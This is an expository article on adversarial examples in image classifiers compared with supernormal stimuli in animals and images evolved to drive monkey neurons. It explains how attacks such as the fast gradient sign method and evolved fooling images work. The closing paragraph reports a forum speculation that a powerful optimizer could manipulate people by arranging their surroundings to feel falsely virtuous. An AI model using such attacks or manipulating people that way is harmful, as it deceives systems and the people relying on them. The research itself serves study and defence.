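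Bullock and Cliff (1996), in *Modelling Biases and Biasing Models*, repeated the simulation 20 times and got the same result. The original model turned each pattern only by right angles, so the network saw it in four orientations. Real objects can appear at any angle, so Bullock and Cliff then used 16 orientations, 22.5 degrees apart. The signals now evolved towards a plain square of one bold colour, which is symmetrical but has none of the structure of a butterfly's wing. When Bullock and Cliff started with complex symmetrical patterns, those also turned into nearly uniform colour. The earlier symmetry had therefore come from turning the patterns only by right angles.

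The colour that evolved was arbitrary. When a run started with a solid, bold colour, such as green, the signal sometimes evolved into a different one, such as blue, because the initial random network happened to respond more strongly to it. This is the kind of hidden preference that Arak and Enquist described. The new colour was not an exaggeration of anything the network had learned to recognise.

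Even the boldness may have had little to do with perception. When a mutation pushed a colour value outside the permitted range, the program reset it to the nearest limit, so values collected at the extremes and seldom left them. Bullock and Cliff added that simple networks tend to favour extreme inputs anyway, as the two made-up networks do.

They also criticized how the model dealt with chance. Enquist and Arak's networks had a random internal disturbance, but the program calculated the average result over infinitely many trials instead of drawing a random number on each one. This rewarded even the tiniest improvement. With real random draws, evolution made less progress, and the signals ended up only slightly more symmetrical than random ones. Because the program kept just one network and one signal at a time, about one run in 20 got stuck at the start. Larger populations mostly solved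 that problem.

Bullock and Cliff compared these models with the animals they were meant to explain. Simulated evolution exploits weak points in a program, just as natural evolution exploits weak points in a gull's recognition system. Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures in a simulated physical world and found that some of them moved by banging parts of their bodies together, which worked because his program did not conserve momentum correctly.

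### Which objections still apply

The criticism of one-dimensional models with few connections doesn't apply to modern image classifiers, which have millions of weights or more and learn from photographs. The problems with random disturbances and single-network populations don't apply either, because developers train classifiers with gradient descent.

Bullock and Cliff's main objection still applies. Developers commonly crop, shift and mirror their training pictures to get more variety, and these choices can create preferences just as the four right angles did. Anyone who finds that a classifier favours a strange pattern has to check whether a different training regime would remove the preference. The search method can also affect the result. If a program that changes pixels keeps them within the permitted range by moving stray values back to the limit, it may produce harsh colours for the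 same reason that the 1994 model did.

Dawkins and Guilford's point about peak shift applies to networks of any size. Evidence of peak shift requires a graded series of stimuli, like Kamo's tails, because a strong response to one strange image is not enough to show it.

### When the receiver changes too

A fixed recognition system is easy to exploit, but in animals these systems evolve, because a female that accepts a mate of the wrong species has fewer young. David Krakauer and Rufus Johnstone (1995) used neural networks to model senders and receivers that evolve together. They found that each exploitable bias was short-lived but new ones kept arising, and that the outcome depended on how much signalling harmed the sender. Adversarial training, which adds the inputs that fooled a model to its training data, may lead to a similar cycle.

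A receiver can also learn during its own life. Kamo, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2002), in *The evolution of signal form*, compared learned with inherited recognition. An earlier version of the work, in Kamo's thesis, gives the details. The network had ten inputs, five hidden units and one output. It had to respond weakly to a "black" signal, with all ten inputs at zero, and strongly to a second signal that began almost as dark and could evolve. The second signal's fitness was

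$$F = 1 - |0.9 - O| - \frac{c}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} x_i^2$$

where $O$ is the network's response, 0.9 is the response that suits both sides, $x_i$ is the level of the signal at input $i$, and $c$ sets how costly a strong signal is. Doubling every level makes the signal four times as costly.

In the inherited version, the network passed its weights, with mutations, to the next generation. In the learned version, each generation started with a new random network, which learned the two signals for a fixed number of training cycles. After this training, a mutant signal appeared and competed with the original for the network's response.

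Signals became highly exaggerated in both versions when they carried no penalty. With a penalty, they settled at an intermediate level that depended on how much each network learned. With fewer than 100 training cycles, signals stayed weaker than in the inherited version. Exaggeration peaked at around 200 to 300 cycles, then fell with further training but remained above the level in the inherited version.

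Kamo and colleagues proposed that a bias in the receiver drives exaggeration. They argued that faster learning of strong signals can't drive it unless senders are related or the same sender and receiver meet repeatedly, because a male who makes a female learn quickly gets no benefit if she applies what she learned to another male. In the simulation, the network has finished learning when the mutant appears, so the mutant can win only if the trained network already responds more strongly to it than to the original. The thesis explains this stronger response as peak shift away from black. Exaggeration stops when the extra response no longer outweighs the added disadvantage of a stronger signal.

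Kamo found no preference for exaggeration in the bird network but a clear one in the later network. The training examples may explain the difference. The bird network was trained to reject patterns of many shapes and sizes. The later network was trained to reject only black, so moving away from black always meant a stronger signal. This second task resembles training on a dim and a bright light, where Ghirlanda and Enquist's overlap model also gives its highest response to a light brighter than both. The two simulations differed in other ways too, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

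### Why biting flies come to blue cloth

All these networks dealt with invented signals, but a more recent study used measured ones to explain why tsetse flies, horse flies and other biting flies that are active by day are strongly attracted to blue objects. People use this attraction to control the flies with blue traps and insecticide-treated cloth. The attraction is puzzling because blue objects are rare in nature and flies have little obvious reason to look for them.

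In *Why are biting flies attracted to blue objects?*, Santer, Akanyeti and colleagues (2023) set out three possible explanations. Flies may mistake a blue object for an animal to bite or for a shaded place to rest, or the attraction may be a by-product of sensitivity to polarized light, which some flies may use to find water. The researchers tested the first two explanations with neural networks.

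The researchers began with the light reflected by 72 kinds of leaf and 72 samples of feathers and hair. For each, they calculated how the five main types of light receptor in a fly's eye would respond in open daylight and in woodland shade. This gave 288 stimuli, each described by five numbers. The networks had five inputs, three hidden units and one output. Some learned to tell animals from leaves in either light, and others learned to tell shaded from unshaded surfaces.

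The team trained 100 networks of each kind on 60% of the stimuli, starting from different random weights, and kept the best of each kind. They used the remaining 40% to check accuracy, and repeated the whole process 20 times with different random selections of stimuli. On average, the animal networks were right 84.7% of the time and the shade networks 99.8% of the time.

The team then tested the networks, none of which had been trained on cloth, on 11 blue, black and violet fabrics from devices known to attract flies. In open daylight, between 75% and 100% of the animal networks classified each fabric as an animal, and none of the shade networks classified any of them as shaded. The networks therefore predict that flies come to blue cloth because they mistake it for a host.

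To find out how the networks did this, the team held one input at a time at its median value, so that it carried no information. The animal networks then did no better than chance, whichever input was fixed. The errors showed that a higher signal from the main blue-sensitive receptor tended to change "leaf" to "animal", and a higher signal from the green-sensitive one did the opposite. Networks with just two inputs did about as well as the full ones if they could compare blue with green. The shade networks relied on darkness and worked just as well with any single receptor.

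This is close to the test that Staddon's argument requires, because the researchers specified what the fly has to avoid. Leaves reflect more green than blue, so a network that has to reject leaves learns to treat blue without green as a sign of an animal. Blue cloth probably reflects more blue relative to green than any real hide does. Inexperienced pollinators are also drawn to blue, although they aren't looking for animals to bite. They too have to pick out things that aren't leaves, and Santer and colleagues suggest that the same comparison of blue with green works for both flies and pollinators.

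The team repeated the calculations with receptor measurements from a tsetse fly and with different assumptions about how receptors respond to light, and their findings held. They also compared the networks with earlier field results. Tsetse flies caught at coloured targets tend to be hungry, as expected if they are looking for a host. Biting flies are most attracted to targets that reflect blue but little green or ultraviolet. The networks matched the blue and green parts of this pattern but showed no strong sign of avoiding ultraviolet. The researchers think this is because neither leaves nor animals reflect much ultraviolet, so training did not require the networks to learn about it.

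These checks used results that were already known. All the fabrics attract flies, so the checks could not show whether the networks would also respond to cloth that flies ignore. The networks had only two categories, but bark, soil and rocks reflect light much as hide does, so a real fly needs other cues, such as smell, to find a host. The study did not rule out a role for polarized light.

It is also unclear whether blue cloth is a supernormal stimulus for these networks. Santer and colleagues counted how many networks classified a fabric as an animal, which doesn't show whether the networks responded more strongly to the fabric than to a real animal. To find out, researchers could compare the networks' scores before the final yes-or-no decision for a series of fabrics ranging from the colour of hide to pure blue. If the scores kept rising past the bluest hide, researchers could use them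 to predict which new fabrics should catch the most flies, then test the prediction in a field trial.

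## Image classifiers fooled by small changes and by meaningless images

Comparisons with animals tend to confuse two kinds of adversarial example: ordinary photographs with changes too small to see, and fooling images, which look meaningless to people. Only the fooling images resemble the gull's red rod, because a photograph with an invisible change doesn't look exaggerated to a person.

### Everything is an ostrich

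Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example". For a picture $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make the network choose that label:

$$\min_r \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $f$ is the network's choice of label, $m$ is the number of pixel values, and the last condition keeps every pixel value within the valid range for an image. The exact minimum is hard to compute, so they approximated it by trading off the size of the change against the network's loss for the wrong label.

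The search succeeded on every picture they tried. They got AlexNet, then a leading photo classifier, to label a random selection of pictures all as "ostrich". The average change was about 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

Random changes cause far fewer errors. When the team added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, the network still classified 51% correctly. The changes found by the search were about one-sixteenth as large and reduced its accuracy to 0%.

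The changes also carried over from one network to another. The team split 60,000 training digits in half, trained a network on each half, and made adversarial examples for one network. The other network got only 5.9% of these wrong. But when the team enlarged the changes by more than half, the other network got 43% wrong, compared with 2.7% for digits with random noise of the same strength.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in tiny "pockets" scattered among ordinary pictures, as the rational numbers are among the reals. A test picture would almost never fall into a pocket by chance, but nearly every picture would have one close by. They offered this only as a possible explanation, and it doesn't explain why adversarial examples carry over between separately trained networks, which have no obvious reason to have pockets in the same places.

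### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like simple sums. Suppose a category's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, $w \cdot x$. An attacker adds a small amount $\epsilon$ to every pixel value with a positive weight and subtracts $\epsilon$ from every one with a negative weight. Each change then raises the score, and the total rise is

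$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \epsilon\,|w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n$$

where $n$ is now the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight. No single pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$, but the effect on the score grows with the number of pixels.

For a typical picture with 150,528 values, an $\epsilon$ of 0.007 and an average weight of 0.01 (an invented figure) raise the score by about 10.5. In the earlier example with scores of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for truck, that would be enough to make the classifier label the cat a truck with over 99% confidence, if the other two scores stayed the same. If the attacker instead chose the direction of each change at random, the increases and decreases would mostly cancel, and with weights of similar size the score would typically move by about 0.03. This would explain why heavy random noise did so little harm to the digits.

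Real networks are not simple sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that their designers deliberately choose nearly linear components because these are easier to train. Over a short distance, the gradient then predicts the score well. Their "fast gradient sign method" is the one-step shortcut described earlier:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

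where $J$ is the loss for the correct label $y$. In the panda picture, $\epsilon$ was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image file.

The method also worked on handwritten digits, with an $\epsilon$ of 0.25, a quarter of the range between ink and blank paper. One network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The changes are easy to see, but people can still read the digits without difficulty.

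Goodfellow and colleagues changed a handwritten 4 by larger and larger amounts in the direction the method gave. The scores for the ten categories changed almost linearly with the size of the change, $\epsilon$. The wrong labels were stable over a wide range of $\epsilon$, which suggests that adversarial examples occupy broad regions rather than small pockets. As the digit became a meaningless image, the predictions became very extreme.

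This test resembles the butterfly experiment, except that a butterfly's wings really do flicker. The digit test increases the amount of a particular pattern of pixel changes. Even for a very simple classifier that only separates 3s from 7s, people can't readily see what the pattern has to do with either digit.

The same arithmetic applies to Ghirlanda and Enquist's overlap model of animal responses, because its index is also a weighted sum. If an animal had enough receptors and followed the model exactly, a tiny change in the stimulation of every receptor could greatly raise its response, but ethologists could not have found such a stimulus by building dummies.

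Linearity may also explain why adversarial examples made for one network also fool others. Networks that learn the same task may end up with similar weights, so a change that lines up with one network's weights would also line up with another's. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for a deep network and tested them on a simple linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same digit 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that linearity does not explain every shared mistake.

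### Networks made of bell curves

A radial-basis network responds only to inputs close to stored examples. For a single stored example $\mu$, its response is

$$p = e^{-\beta \lVert x - \mu \rVert^2}$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly the response falls with distance. This is the same shape as one of Spence's bell curves, except that it falls off in every direction and not just along one dimension.

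Goodfellow and colleagues found that such a network misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. Such a network is an exception to the weak version of the comparison because it mostly stops responding outside its training range.

Radial-basis networks resist the attack, but they have trouble recognizing a shifted or rotated digit because it can be far from every stored example. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deeper networks that also resisted the attack, but every version that did made many errors even on its own training data.

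### Patterns that look like nothing

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved images much as Enquist and Arak had evolved signals, without starting from photographs. The program mutated an image, ran it through the network, and kept it if the network's confidence in any category was higher than for any earlier image.

They tried two ways of storing an image. In one, each pixel mutated separately, which gave images like television static. In the other, a formula set each pixel's colour from its position, so one mutation could change the whole image, and shapes tended to repeat or mirror one another. They used a network for handwritten digits and a version of AlexNet trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs to recognise 1,000 categories.

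| Network | How images evolved | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Pixel by pixel | 200 | 99.99% |
| Digits | By formula | 200 | 99.99% |
| Photographs | Pixel by pixel | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| Photographs | By formula | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Static therefore seldom fooled the photograph network, although it reached at least 99% confidence in 45 categories. Many of the formula images reached 99.99%, but their median confidence was 88.11%, similar to the network's confidence in natural photographs. A supernormal stimulus must draw a stronger response than the natural one, and the typical formula image did not clearly do so.

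Some of these images seem to exaggerate a real feature. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Many images repeated one element. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell, though only a little. A real remote control has a limited number of buttons, but the network's confidence rose when there were more. People can pick up some of what the networks respond to. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* reports that people who had to guess a computer's label for adversarial images scored well above chance.

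The repetition may come largely from the search method, since formulas of this kind tend to produce regular images regardless of which images the network scores highly. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the elaborate geometry came from the search and was not needed to fool a network. They gave a digit-recognition network 10,000 samples of random noise, and it assigned 98.35% of them to some digit with more than 50% confidence. However, about half the values in such noise are negative, and pictures of digits contain no negative values.

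Of the noise images that the network mistook for digits, it labelled 45.3% as 5s and none as 8s. Random noise doesn't resemble a 5 more than an 8, so this bias looks more like Arak and Enquist's hidden preferences than like a response to an exaggerated signal.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether a second network, trained in the same way from different random weights, would give the images the same labels as the first. The two photograph networks gave 64.4% of the formula images the same label, but both had at least 99% confidence in only 6.1% of them, so only part of what the search found applied to both networks.

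It was harder to evolve images that the network confidently labeled as dogs or cats. Photographs of these animals make up a large share of ImageNet, so the network may have learned them better. The confidences may also have been low because softmax makes them add up to 100% across all classes. An image that resembles one breed of dog will usually resemble others too, so the confidence is split among them and can be low for each breed even when the network responds strongly to dogs in general.

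Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation for fooling images is that a classifier learns only the boundaries between categories. These boundaries divide up all possible images, including the vast majority that don't look like anything, so each category's region is much larger than the part its training pictures occupy. An image can therefore lie deep inside the "starfish" region, far from any boundary, and still be far from any picture of a starfish. A photograph misclassified because of an invisible change, by contrast, lies just across a boundary.

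### Why confidence can keep rising

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a very common type of network, almost any input can reach near-certain confidence if someone multiplies all its values by a large enough number. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, passes on a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. As long as no unit switches between these two states, each category's score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The space of possible inputs therefore divides into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region

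$$z_k(x) = v_k \cdot x + a_k$$

Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$. The input moves outwards along a straight line. The regions have no dents, so the line can't leave one and later return to it. There are only finitely many regions, so beyond some value of $\alpha$ the input must stay in one region for good. From then on, the scores are

$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

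The gap between the highest score and the others grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so softmax's confidence in the top category approaches 100% as $\alpha$ increases. The proof assumes only that no two categories have identical weights in that region.

Suppose $v_k \cdot x$ is 0.3, 0.1 and 0 for three categories and the constants are zero. The confidence in the leading category is 39% for the original input, 84% when $\alpha$ is 10, and over 99.99% when $\alpha$ is 50.

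Multiplying every pixel value in an image is like making a light brighter or a noise louder. The rats responded more to louder noise only when responding to it had earned them food. In a ReLU network, by contrast, confidence in some category eventually rises as the multiplier grows, whatever the network has learned and even if the starting image is random pixels.

Pixel values have a limit too, so the theorem does not strictly apply to pictures. Hein and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which they scaled up random noise until a network had 99.9% confidence in some category. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a digit network and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten categories. They then lowered any pixel value above the limit to the limit. For all four networks they tested, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still got more than 95% confidence.

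Another experiment compared real test pictures with smoothed noise, then searched for small changes to the noise that would increase the classifier's confidence. The table gives the average confidence in the leading category.

| Training pictures | Real test pictures | Noise | Noise after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.1% | 46.3% | 100.0% |
| House numbers | 98.0% | 72.0% | 100.0% |
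| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 75.1% | 61.4% | 100.0% |

All four networks were less confident in ordinary noise than in real pictures, so being outside the training range was not enough to produce an extreme response without a search. After the search, the networks were more confident in the noise than in the average real picture, most clearly on CIFAR-100. It is harder to tell whether the noise also exceeded the real pictures they were most confident in, because confidence in many of those must also be close to 100%. Comparing the raw scores would be a better test.

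Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial-basis network's confidence falls, rather than rises, far from all its stored examples. Every bell curve is close to zero there, so all the categories get about the same score and the confidence falls to an even split among them. Whether confidence rises or falls far from the data therefore depends on the network's design as well as its training examples.

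### Real signals that people can't see

These findings don't settle whether an invisible change to a photograph exploits a meaningless quirk of the network or alters something that helps to tell cats from dogs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued for the second explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*.

They defined a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number. With two categories, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

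$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is robust if it still agrees after the worst change $\delta$ that an attacker may make:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\big] > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps a network classify ordinary pictures, but a small change to a picture can make the feature indicate the wrong class. The usual training loss rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

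To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. They took each CIFAR-10 picture, chose another category at random, changed the picture slightly until a normal network put it in that category, and labeled it with that category. A picture of a dog that the network classified as a cat became a training example of a cat, although people still saw a dog.

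A new network trained only on these pictures correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary photographs, compared with 95.3% for a normally trained network and 10% for guessing. The changes were therefore not just quirks of the first network, because the second learned something from them that applied to real photographs.

The new labels in that experiment may have contained a little information about what was visible in the pictures. The team ruled this out with a stricter version, in which they replaced each category with a fixed other one, so that every dog, for example, was labeled a cat. The visible content of the pictures now consistently pointed to the wrong answer, but the new network still got 43.7% right.

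On this account, an adversarial example is closer to a supernormal stimulus than it first appears, because a fast flicker and a pattern of cat-like pixels are both real signs of what the recognition system detects. But a sign is exaggerated only if there is more of it than in the real thing, and the experiment didn't measure whether the altered dog images had more of the pattern than real cat images do.

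*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether such patterns should be called useful. Ilyas and colleagues tested them only on networks that learn from labelled pictures. The paper counts a feature as useful only if it helps under many ways of learning, as the features people rely on should.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial examples may have other causes. Preetum Nakkiran had built some that did not fool other networks and could not be used to teach a new network the real categories. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (January 2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues tried to measure how common each kind is. They attacked one network, then showed the altered pictures to four others with the same design but different random starting weights. If the change involves a real signal, the other four should also respond to it. If their outputs hardly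 change, the attack has probably found what Crawford and colleagues call an "adversarial bug", a flaw specific to the attacked network.

When the changes were very small, a sizable share of the successful attacks were bugs, but above a certain strength, most used real signals. Examples that the team had designed not to fool the other networks were also fragile. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts, the attacked network again labelled 85.7% of them correctly, compared with 4.5% for ordinary attacks.

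The method assumes that networks with different starting weights learn the same real signals, and Crawford and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for some network designs. They also think that bugs and real signals lie on a continuum. Still, their result narrows Ilyas and colleagues' claim. The least visible changes are the most likely to be blind spots, so they resemble an exaggerated signal the least.

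### Too many features for the neurons

The superposition hypothesis attributes the effect of small changes to interference between features that share neurons. In normal use, few features are active at once and the interference stays small. An attacker can switch on many features a little, all chosen because they spill over onto the same target. If attack feature $i$ has strength $\delta_i$ and overlaps with the target by $c_i$, the target receives

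$$\sum_i \delta_i\, c_i$$

This is the argument Goodfellow and colleagues made about pixels, applied to features. Many contributions that are each too small to matter add up to a large one.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in toy networks that compressed 100 features into 20 units and then reconstructed them. The rarer each feature was in the data, the more features a network packed into its units. Across 30 such networks, those with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to attack, except for a dip in vulnerability where features paired up in opposite directions. The reverse also held in these networks. When Gorton and Lewis used adversarial training to make them more robust, superposition fell.

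The evidence from real classifiers is weaker, because nobody knows how to control superposition in them directly. Gorton and Lewis compared versions of an ImageNet classifier with different amounts of adversarial training. For each version, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the classifier's internal activity from a small number of features. This worked better for the more robust versions, which suggests that they had less superposition. In the last stage of the classifier, a strong attack also activated 2.8 times as many features as clean pictures did, but a one-step attack activated hardly any more than clean pictures.

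Better reconstruction is only an indirect sign of less superposition, and Gorton and Lewis accept that other causes may contribute. They think a new network can learn from the altered pictures in the mislabelled-picture experiment because those pictures activate mixtures of individually useful circuits that interfere with each other. The 63.3% result is therefore consistent with both explanations.

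In October 2025, Stevinson and colleagues published a later test using toy networks and vision transformers, a newer kind of image classifier. How often features occurred, and which ones occurred together, determined how the networks packed them, and this packing made the networks' weaknesses predictable. They concluded that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but may not be necessary. An attack finds whichever weakness needs the smallest change, which may differ between networks.

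Superposition fits the comparison with animals less well than Ilyas and colleagues' account does. A longer tail or a faster flicker strengthens the relevant signal, whereas an attack that exploits superposition activates many unrelated features that happen to overlap with the relevant one. The resulting image need not contain more of anything a real example has.

### How robust classifiers are in 2026

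Adversarial training is still the main defence. In 2018, Hein and colleagues wrote that it was the only defence they knew of that later attacks had not broken, apart from methods with mathematical guarantees, which worked only for small networks.

Researchers usually measure robustness as the share of test pictures that a network still classifies correctly when an attacker may change every pixel value by up to a fixed amount. A common limit is 8/255, about 3% of the full range. Crawford and colleagues (2026) report 61.6% at this limit for a network with adversarial training. The best classifiers probably do better, because the researchers were studying attacks and used a well-established network design. A stronger attack could lower the figure.

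So a defended network of this kind fails on more than a third of images under attack, even when they are small pictures from familiar categories. Larger changes do more damage. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network's protection broke down when the changes reached around 32/255, or about an eighth of the full range, where attacks began to alter the signals the network relies on.

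## Images built to drive real brains

An ethologist has to guess which features of a dummy matter, but a neuroscientist with an electrode in an animal's visual cortex can search for them the way an attacker searches for adversarial examples. The neuroscientist shows the animal an image, measures a neuron's firing rate in spikes per second, and changes the image to raise that rate.

Most of this work uses macaque monkeys. Signals from the eye first reach the primary visual cortex (V1), where neurons respond to simple features such as the orientation of an edge. They then pass through an intermediate area, V4, to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where many neurons respond most to complex things such as faces or bodies.

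### Evolving a picture for one neuron

In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (2019), Ponce, Xiao and colleagues evolved images for IT neurons much as Nguyen and colleagues had for classifiers. A generative network trained on more than a million photographs turned lists of 4,096 numbers into colour images. Each experiment began with 40 grey textures. A monkey kept its eyes on a spot while each image appeared for a tenth of a second. The program kept the ten lists whose images drew the most spikes, then mutated and recombined lists to make 30 new ones. This continued for up to 250 generations, over one to three hours.

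The team first tried the method on a version of AlexNet. Most of the evolved images activated their target unit more strongly than any of more than 1.4 million photographs did. For the unit that detects honeycombs, the evolved image activated it about 40% more strongly than the best photograph did.

They then ran 46 experiments in six monkeys, recording from single neurons or small clusters. In 45 of them, the response to the evolved images rose significantly. In 25 experiments, the strongest responses to evolved images and reference pictures differed significantly, and the response to the evolved image was stronger in 24 of those. The reference pictures came from a set of either 108 or 2,550, far fewer than the team used for AlexNet, so a larger collection might have contained a photograph that evoked a stronger response. In one of the few experiments where a photograph did evoke the strongest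 response, the photograph showed an animal caretaker in a protective mask and gown.

For one neuron, five of the ten most effective photographs showed a monkey's head and torso. In three separate runs, the image evolved for that neuron was a brown object on a plain background, topped by a smaller pink or brown patch with dark spots. The image for a site that preferred monkey faces had a tan area with two large black dots side by side and a light area below. Images for other sites showed a small black square or unidentifiable shapes. Like the gull's red rod, the face-like images keep a few features of the real thing and lose the rest.

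Ponce and colleagues suggest that a neuron may respond along an axis that continues past anything the animal normally encounters, which is close to the strong version of the comparison. They also used AlexNet to rank photographs by their similarity to a site's evolved image. The most similar photographs evoked more spikes than the others, and the evolved images evoked the most. This is a graded series of a kind, but the similarity measure combines thousands of features, so it doesn't show which one the evolved image exaggerates.

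In a follow-up study, *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) ran 154 pairs of searches. Each pair used two generators, one that makes textures without whole objects and one that makes realistic pictures of objects. The table shows how often searches with each generator significantly raised the firing rate.

| Area | Texture generator | Object generator |
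|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Rear part of IT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

At one IT site, the first generator produced a brown curved surface and the second a bird-like creature on grass. The two images evoked similar firing rates, and the bird's neck had the same curved edge. The neuron seems to have responded to the edge, and the rest of each picture came from the generator. Unlike IT neurons, units in AlexNet-style networks responded more to the textures at every layer tested, even the last.

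Wang and Ponce also found that a neuron's response could form a bell curve or a steady ramp, depending on how close the search came to the neuron's preferred features. A curve that keeps rising may therefore be one side of a bell curve whose peak the experimenter never reached. The same could be true of responses to a series of dummies that ends too soon.

### Searching a model of the cortex

Showing every candidate image to a monkey is slow, so Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used a network model of the visual cortex to search for images, then showed the results to monkeys. The images pushed targeted V4 sites beyond their naturally occurring firing rates. The method could also control activity across whole populations of sites, though not perfectly.

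*How well do models of visual cortex generalize* describes V4 recordings from three macaques. The experimenters used AlexNet's internal activity to model each recording site, then synthesized pixel patterns that the model predicted would make the site fire strongly. For comparison, they used 640 grey-scale images, each showing a computer-rendered object on a random natural background. "Natural" images in such a comparison are only natural-looking, and driving a site harder than the best of 640 composites is a fairly weak test.

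Ponce and colleagues report that images they evolved using the responses of real neurons could excite those neurons more strongly than images optimized on network models of them. A search through a model is therefore likely to understate how strongly a neuron can respond.

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to the human brain, though only to whole regions. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks*, published in 2025, synthesized images to activate the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. The images were chosen to maximize the response of a model fitted to brain scans, so a high score only predicted a strong response in the amygdala.

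### Small changes to ordinary photographs

None of these searches limited how much an image could change. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, started from photographs and allowed only small changes, as in the panda attack. They measured a site's sensitivity as

$$\tilde{s}(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < \epsilon} \big|r(x) - r(x+\delta)\big|\Big]$$

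where $r$ is the firing rate, $\delta$ is the change to photograph $x$, and $\sigma$ is how much the site's response normally varies from one photograph to another. Dividing by $\sigma$ puts neurons and network units on the same scale. The limit $\epsilon$ applies to the square root of the summed squared changes. Turning one pixel from black to white costs 1.73. Spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, an $\epsilon$ of 1 is less than one step of 255 per value, and an $\epsilon$ of 10 is between six and seven steps.

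Researchers used an adversarially trained classifier to model 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Each day they attacked the model by altering photographs, showed the altered photographs to the monkey, and refitted the model to the neurons' actual responses. By the sixth day, the smallest image changes shifted the neurons' firing 2.7 times as much as they had on the second day.

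Units in an ordinary classifier were about ten times as sensitive as the IT sites, but units in two adversarially trained classifiers were slightly less sensitive than the sites. This second gap may be larger than measured, because Guo and colleagues could attack the networks directly but could reach the neurons only through an imperfect model. People could barely detect the smallest changes. Fifty online volunteers who judged whether two briefly shown pictures were identical were right 51% of the time at an $\epsilon$ of 1, compared with 50% for guessing.

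As with classifiers, the direction of the change mattered. Random noise of the same size changed the neurons' firing much less. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* reports a similar result in mouse V1. Researchers found the image that most excited each neuron, then made variants designed to keep the response high. Images altered in random directions produced only 55% of the response that those variants did, although their pixel values were closer to the original's.

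For 17 of the monkey's sites, Guo and colleagues took photographs from the category that the site responded to least and altered them to raise its firing. At an average $\epsilon$ of 4, the site fired as much as it did for the category it responded to most. At 10, it fired at 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for that category. Guo and colleagues call these altered pictures "superstimuli".

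The label is a little generous, because the figure of 216 is an average over photographs and the best single photograph may have done better. Ponce and colleagues used a stricter test, comparing maximum responses. The altered pictures also didn't come to look like the site's preferred category. An altered dog still looked like a dog, so it is closer to the invisible changes that fool classifiers than to the rod shown to gull chicks. Both kinds of extreme input therefore exist for neurons in the same part of the brain.

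### A neuron is not a judgement

None of these experiments shows that a monkey mistook a dog for anything else, because the monkey only had to look at a spot. Guo and colleagues showed each picture for 100 milliseconds and counted spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds after it appeared. They ask why primate vision seems so robust if its neurons are this sensitive. Perhaps it is less robust than it seems, or perhaps the brain corrects the errors by combining many neurons or at a later stage.

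The paper prompted a discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many people write about AI risk, under the title *[Link] Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*. One comment called the altered dogs superstimuli for neurons that normally prefer pressure gauges. The discussion also included two opposite conclusions about human values. The hopeful one was that if a trained network's concept of "dog" is as robust as a monkey's, a machine could also learn a concept of "good" as robust as a person's. The pessimistic one was that a powerful optimizer could maximize activity in someone's "virtue detector" brain areas by arranging their surroundings in a way that would feel extremely virtuous to them and to nobody else.

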